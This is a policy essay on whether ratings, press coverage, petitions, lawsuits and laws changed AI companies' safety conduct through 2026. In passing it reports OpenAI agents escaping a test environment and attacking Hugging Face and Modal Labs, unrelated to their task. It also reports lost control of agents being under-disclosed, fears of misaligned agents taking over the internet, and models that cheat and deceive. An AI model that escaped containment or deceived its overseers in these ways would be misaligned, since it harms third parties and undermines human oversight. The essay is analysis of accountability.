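Competition is a more serious alternative explanation. OpenAI was sharing information with FLI by July 2025, and it overtook Google DeepMind in that month's edition of FLI's ranking. FLI's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), gave OpenAI's cooperation as one of the reasons. A year later Google DeepMind was responding to FLI too. It may have been following OpenAI, but OpenAI's lead was visible only because FLI had published a ranking, so the two explanations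 are hard to separate. FLI had also marked companies down in 2024 for not engaging.

FLI also made the survey easier to answer by cutting it from 85 questions to 34, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. A company that had refused the long survey might have answered the short one without feeling any more pressure.

xAI went the other way. It answered in 2024, when most of its larger rivals would not, and did not answer in 2026. FLI could do little about that except grade it, and xAI's grade was already poor. This kind of pressure probably works best on companies that want a reputation for safety and have some chance of getting one.

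None of the four companies seems to have explained publicly why it began to answer. Still, FLI asked for specific information and got it, and no other explanation fits the change as well. The answers help graders judge whistleblowing rules and outside testing, but they don't show that any company tests its models more carefully than it did in 2024.

### OpenAI's whistleblowing policy

FLI had graded companies on how they treat whistleblowers since the first edition of its AI Safety Index. By the second edition, OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, and Hardin lists this among the reasons the company rose in the rankings. The timing and subject of the change are consistent with FLI's grading having influenced OpenAI.

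OpenAI had a more pressing reason than a grade to publish its whistleblowing policy. In May 2024, seven months before FLI's first index, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees agree never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. FLI itself wrote in its July 2025 report that OpenAI had published the policy only after media reports about its restrictive terms.

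If the scandal explains the policy, the case still counts as outside pressure, but the credit belongs to the journalists and the former employees who talked to them. What they revealed embarrassed the company in front of its own staff, whom it needed to keep. A grade from FLI's panel could cause only slight embarrassment of that kind.

Publishing a policy is also a smaller change than following one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

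### A model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case is the only one of the five in which critics confronted a company with an earlier promise and then got roughly the document they wanted. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. In early April, Fortune and other outlets pointed out that this seemed to break promises Google had made to the White House and at international summits. Google published a short card on 16 April.

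The best-known complaint is an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, in which sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The letter came at the end of August, four months after the card appeared, so it could not have prompted the card. If outside pressure worked, the pressure came from the April news stories.

Google told TechCrunch that the March version was experimental and that it would publish a card once the model was generally available. General availability came in June, but the card appeared about two months earlier. Google seems to have planned to publish it anyway, though criticism may have hurried it along. The evidence for that influence is suggestive at best, because Google had also started charging developers for the model in April, which made "experimental" harder to defend.

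Critics found the April card thin, but Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments. The journalists had an advantage over anyone who might have quoted Principle 20 to Google, because they could point to a specific missing document and everyone could see when it was published.

### Safety frameworks from Meta and xAI

In December 2024 FLI's experts gave Meta and xAI an F for safety frameworks because neither had published one. Within ten weeks Meta had a framework and xAI had a draft.

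The deadline set in Seoul explains the frameworks from Meta and xAI about as well as their bad grades from FLI do. Both companies had promised there, seven months before FLI graded anyone, to publish a framework by the February 2025 summit. Of the three companies that FLI failed for having no framework, Meta and xAI published something by the deadline and Zhipu did not. In March 2025, METR counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Five of those twelve were companies that FLI had graded, which leaves seven of the fourteen that it had not. In this rough comparison, two out of three is not meaningfully better than seven out of fourteen, and some of the seven may have published before FLI's first report came out.

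Governments, which are also outsiders, set that deadline. The frameworks are therefore fair evidence that outside pressure can work when companies are given a date and asked for something anyone can check, but poor evidence that FLI's grades were the cause.

Later revisions have a different explanation, legal deadlines. According to the July 2026 index, five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. xAI now has a framework, but the index's reviewers found no procedure at the company that links crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release.

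### What research on ratings predicts

Outside AI, there is good evidence that ratings can change conduct. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred American companies and a firm that rated their environmental records for socially responsible investors. The rating firm had greatly expanded its coverage, so many companies received a rating for the first time for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. That gave the researchers a comparison group. Companies that got poor ratings went on to improve their environmental performance more than other companies did, especially where improvement was cheap or where they stood to gain more from it. (Chatterji later became OpenAI's first chief economist.)

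Chatterji and Toffel could measure how companies responded to environmental ratings by using data on toxic emissions, which companies report to the US government whether or not anyone rates them. Nothing similar exists for AI safety, so a company's next grade on FLI's index is the main measure of whether it responded to the last one. Investors were also using the environmental ratings to decide what to buy, but there is little sign that they use FLI's.

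FLI's scores show nearly the reverse of what Chatterji and Toffel found. Between December 2024 and July 2026, the three companies that started highest (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) gained 0.65 points on average. The three that started lowest gained 0.11 on average, and of those only Meta's score rose, while xAI's and Z.ai's fell. The comparison is loose because FLI changed its indicators and some of its graders in between. The scores do fit the finding that companies respond where responding is easy, since OpenAI gained the most, partly by posting a policy and answering questions.

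Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a longer view of whether such gains last. Its researchers score AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, such as the sources of their training data. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025.

The rise in 2024 is a good example of direct influence. Instead of searching for information as they had before, the researchers asked developers to submit it, and each developer disclosed something new on about 17 indicators on average. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team rewrote some indicators and added companies, including the secretive xAI. But if the rating had led companies to disclose more over the long term, scores should not have ended up so near their starting point.

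### The turn towards slowing down in 2026

In 2023, no head of a leading laboratory publicly offered to stop if the others did. In 2026, several wanted a way to slow down. The order of events gives some idea of why their position changed.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic discloses that its unreleased Mythos model can find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for years |
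| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to slow or pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 4 September | State lawmakers ask the laboratories to agree on a way to pace development |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes a plan for slowing down, and other laboratory heads back a slower pace |
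| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay to Anthropic's next training run |

Anthropic changed its position before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have started the shift. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) reported that in June the company argued the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Anthropic said it was worried that AI was starting to build its own successors. By then, more than 80% of the company's code came from Claude, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

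In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. This looks more like pressure from inside the companies than from outside. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day it came out, when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some of them saw a risk in signing.

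But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, according to Axios, and Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. If executives helped to write the petition, they were hardly yielding to it. The petition also contains no demands on the companies themselves. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

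As in 2017, signers did not speak for their employers. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in The Wall Street Journal against restricting superintelligence to "a few institutions" and was surprised that the debate was so full of doom.

Two other causes fit the timing of the July statement. The employees published it a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which Altman called the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". The US government had also spent the previous two months restricting models under few clear rules. It got Anthropic's two newest models suspended for several weeks and forced OpenAI to stagger a release. A company in that position might well prefer an agreed international system to more surprise orders. But the signatories' comments suggest different reasons. Of the 70 who left a public comment, only one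 mentioned Hugging Face, and many wrote about the speed of AI research and the pressure of competition, both of which they could see from the inside.

### September's requests and replies

The request that best fits the test came from American state politicians. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI asked all the laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Eight days later, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

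Endorsing a slower pace does not set up a framework for it, and the laboratories were also under pressure from other people that week. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described a dispute among their staff. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

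Amodei gave his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was convinced by the speed at which AI was now improving AI, and by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Neither reason involves pressure from lawmakers, campaigners or his own staff. Such pressure may still have influenced him, but his account gives more weight to an incident and a technical trend.

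The clearest response of the month was to a competitor. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, with badges, desks and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's reply was quick, public and specific, and it named what prompted it. Critics had wanted independent audits at least since the 2023 pause letter. But as Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, pointed out, OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. It was more willing to match a rival's voluntary step than to accept a similar legal requirement.

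In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to win staff, customers and favourable press. When recruits tell him that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few people have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

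He is describing his own company's success, without naming the practices or the rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice to please the company, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. He also thinks that Anthropic's race for safety comes with a race for more powerful AI, and that rivals who copy Anthropic copy both. Even so, the theory fits OpenAI's whistleblowing policy and its reply on evaluators better than a theory of public shame does, because in both cases OpenAI had to think about people who might work for it.

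### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if necessary.

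This is a change in what a company did, and it had drawbacks for Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before, so it also had new shareholders to consider. It acted alone, though its rewritten policy no longer required it to do so in a close race.

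The delay gave critics only part of what they wanted. In July, FLI had urged Anthropic to restore its promise to pause alone. Anthropic delayed alone but did not restore the promise, so nobody can hold it to delaying alone again. The delay lasted six weeks at one company, whereas in 2023 FLI had wanted a pause of at least six months at every laboratory, with outside verification.

The delay also slows progress by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research carried on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about a twentieth of the delay's length. Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. The forecasters are more hopeful about another measure in the same essay, a wait of 14 days before Anthropic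 uses each new frontier model to speed up its research. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, they expect it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
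|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on the forecasters' assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. They also measure only when dangerous abilities arrive. Stronger protection for the weights could prevent a theft whether or not those abilities arrive three days later. The delay might be worth much more than two or three days, judged by Anthropic's stated purpose.

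The case for outside influence is weak. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had acted "proactively" and that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. No law required the delay. OpenAI had already halted some of its training in August, after the Hugging Face breach. Amodei's September essay had urged every company to act as if the breach had happened to it, so the most likely single trigger was an incident at a competitor.

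The test may be too strict, because it requires a request followed by a response, and critics can also work slowly by persuading the people who later join or run the companies. Victoria Krakovna, for example, co-founded FLI, signed the pause letter in 2023 as a DeepMind researcher, and signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 while still at Google. When hundreds of a company's employees ask for a way to slow down, some of them are repeating arguments that outsiders had made for years. Nobody could show how much of the November decision came from this kind of persuasion, and Amodei has reason to describe the decision as Anthropic's own idea whether or not it was.

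### Did anyone cite the old promises?

The employees' statement of July 2026 does not refer to any earlier principle or pledge, and none of the 70 comments mentions Asilomar or the 2023 letter. One OpenAI employee, Jason Wolfe, quoted his company's position that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI, and said he strongly agreed. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too great to leave to "voluntary industry commitments alone". Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, complained of the industry's "core structural weakness", its lack of credible plans for controlling superintelligent AI. He gave no source, but the phrase seems to come from FLI's December 2025 index. If so, his is the only comment that draws on the scorecards, and at least one person inside a graded company had accepted their criticism.

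Demis Hassabis would have been the obvious person to remind of the 2017 Asilomar principles, because he had signed them. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, named him in her comment as a leader who supports the ability to slow down, but she did not mention that he had signed. He attaches the same conditions to his support as the other laboratory heads do, and the July 2026 index notes that such proposals do not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

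Amodei, who attended the Asilomar conference, mentions the 2023 letter in his September essay, but only to reject it. He thinks that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argues that today's models can cheat and deceive, so researchers would now have something to study during a slowdown.

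That is a reasonable argument about alignment research. It works less well against the rest of FLI's 2023 proposal, which was to use the pause to write shared safety protocols and have outside experts audit them. Amodei's first step in 2026 was to let independent evaluators into the company to check its practices. Anthropic did not need a model that could deceive people to do that, and it could have started in 2023.

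## Can a company be compelled to keep an old promise?

Anthropic chose to let outside evaluators in, and no law obliges it to keep them. Outsiders can force an AI company to keep a promise only if the promise takes a form that some authority will enforce. Commitments range from public pledges, which nobody can enforce, to duties under statutes that carry fines. Even the statutes mostly hold a company to its current policy, not to an older one it has since rewritten.

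| Means | Who can enforce it | What can follow a breach | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody | Bad publicity | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | The person who sued | Damages or a court order | Jury found that Musk had sued too late |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California, October 2025 | The state's attorney general | A ruling by a San Francisco court, with no set penalty | No known court case under it |
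| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Complaints from watchdogs, no known penalty |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | No known fine |

### A new pledge at the White House

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to bring in an independent outside auditor and have a board committee read the audit reports.

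Trump called the AI companies' accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously committed to them.

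The accord became more definite on 3 December, when Trump's AI task force met the companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by that second date. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems right, within limits. Companies did fairly well at publishing safety frameworks when the Seoul commitments gave them a date, and hiring an auditor is just as easy to check, provided they say whom they hired.

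It is much less clear what the auditor will check. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its internal standards even if they require very little.

A pledge like this can also be a stopgap before legislation. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies wrote that they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball said Congress was at an impasse.

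### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding

Musk, who signed both the Asilomar principles and the pause letter, had already gone to court. He argued that he gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit, to develop AI safely, and that Sam Altman and Brockman betrayed that purpose by turning it into a for-profit company. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026.

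The parties disputed whether anyone had made Musk a promise. Altman denied ever telling him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers had Brockman's private journal, in which he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the nonprofit" from Musk and convert it without him. The entry suggests that Brockman saw a moral problem with the conversion, but it does not prove that a contract existed.

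On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI could be held to its old promises. Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal.

Time limits for suing over a broken promise usually run from the breach, or from when the plaintiff should have noticed it, so age alone doesn't make a promise unenforceable. But companies tend to move away from their promises in stages, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. A plaintiff may have little to complain of after the first small change, but may miss the deadline by waiting for a bigger one.

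The trial was also a poor place to argue about whether OpenAI was careful enough, because the case was about an alleged agreement between a donor and the people who took his money. When Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered him and his lawyers not to talk about extinction again. A member of the public who had given OpenAI nothing would have had an even harder time in court.

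### OpenAI's agreement with California

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was in a stronger position than Musk because state law has him supervise charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI. His office declined to join Musk's suit and in June 2025 refused to reconsider, as MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported. Bonta had better leverage because he could object to OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

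On 27 October 2025 the two sides signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Bonta agreed not to object, and OpenAI accepted conditions that included these:

- On safety and security, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
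- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Delaware's attorney general secured similar terms.

The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes under the memorandum, which neither side can end without the other's written consent. OpenAI can't rewrite this agreement alone, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its pause pledge with its own board's approval. The memorandum also partly protects an old promise, because OpenAI must publish its 2018 Charter as the principles it will follow. The posted Charter still includes the clause on helping a rival, which is missing from OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles. A judge would struggle to order OpenAI to act on that clause, but Bonta could object if OpenAI removed it.

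The memorandum sets no fine. If OpenAI broke a condition, Bonta would have to ask the court to order compliance, and he no longer has his best leverage, the power to hold up the restructuring. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the deal was full of holes.

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, reviewed 20 of the commitments. It rated five as met and eight as "presumed" met, because outsiders saw no sign of a breach but could not confirm compliance. It judged three potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

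Three of the assessment's five signatories work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which is suing OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, so they are hardly neutral. Even so, the signatories' ratings are restrained, and they did not call any commitment definitely broken. They also credited OpenAI for testimony from the *Musk* trial, in which Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. The committee has had this authority since September 2024, so the delays may have happened before the memorandum.

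OpenAI met the condition about an extra director on 9 September, weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review a year after the deal, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. But it was exactly what OpenAI had agreed to do. This condition, which set a number and a date, worked, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its directors think only of the mission when they decide how to test a model.

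### Laws that bind companies to their own policies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes safety frameworks legally binding. Jenner & Block's *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* describes it as the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier models. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must not make materially misleading statements about their compliance with the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

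One million dollars is a small sum for a large developer. At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure in the spring of 2026, it would have lasted less than half an hour.

Under SB 53, developers also write their own frameworks and can change them. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and is then bound by the weaker version. The law permits changes like Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, as long as the company explains them.

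Making promises legally binding may encourage companies to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the newer document leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. The newer document also mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, although the models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept its strictest promises in the document with less legal weight.

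Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, claimed in September that OpenAI had broken the law, SB 53, by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Only the attorney general can act on such a complaint. OpenAI has since urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, after working against mandatory audits in other states.

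The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could start issuing fines in August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company with €20 billion in annual sales could face a fine of up to €600 million. Meta refused to sign the voluntary Code of Practice in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

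### Suing over misleading claims

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on older and more general laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

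OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The size of the penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted eighty incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

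If Bonta wins, public assurances about safety will carry more legal risk, whether or not a company meant them as commitments. The Federal Trade Commission could take a similar approach, and in October it demanded documents on safety from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the argument works best against a company that claims to do one thing while doing another. It is weaker against a company that announces it is dropping a promise, because the company deceives nobody about that promise after the announcement.

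### Why the Asilomar principles fit none of these

Nobody could have used these means to enforce the Asilomar principles directly, partly because of who signed. Demis Hassabis signed in 2017 as an individual, whereas Pichai signed the 2026 accord for Google. Musk could point to a donation when he claimed that OpenAI owed him something, but nobody gave a laboratory money or permission in return for a signature at Asilomar, so nobody had a bargain to enforce. No leading company seems to have advertised that it follows the 23 principles either, so an attorney general would have no such claim to challenge as misleading.

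The other obstacle is the principles' wording. A court or regulator can't measure "commensurate care" without first deciding how much care it requires, and the 2017 text doesn't name anyone to decide. By contrast, a court can count the directors who sit on only one board, and a regulator can check whether a developer has passed 10^26 operations.

A company could still make a principle legally enforceable by copying it into its SB 53 framework. If a developer followed Principle 21 and promised there to match its safety efforts to the expected impact of its risks, California's attorney general could sue it for falling short. The best evidence would probably be the company's own estimate of the danger compared with its safety budget, so the case would be easiest to bring against a developer that had published both.
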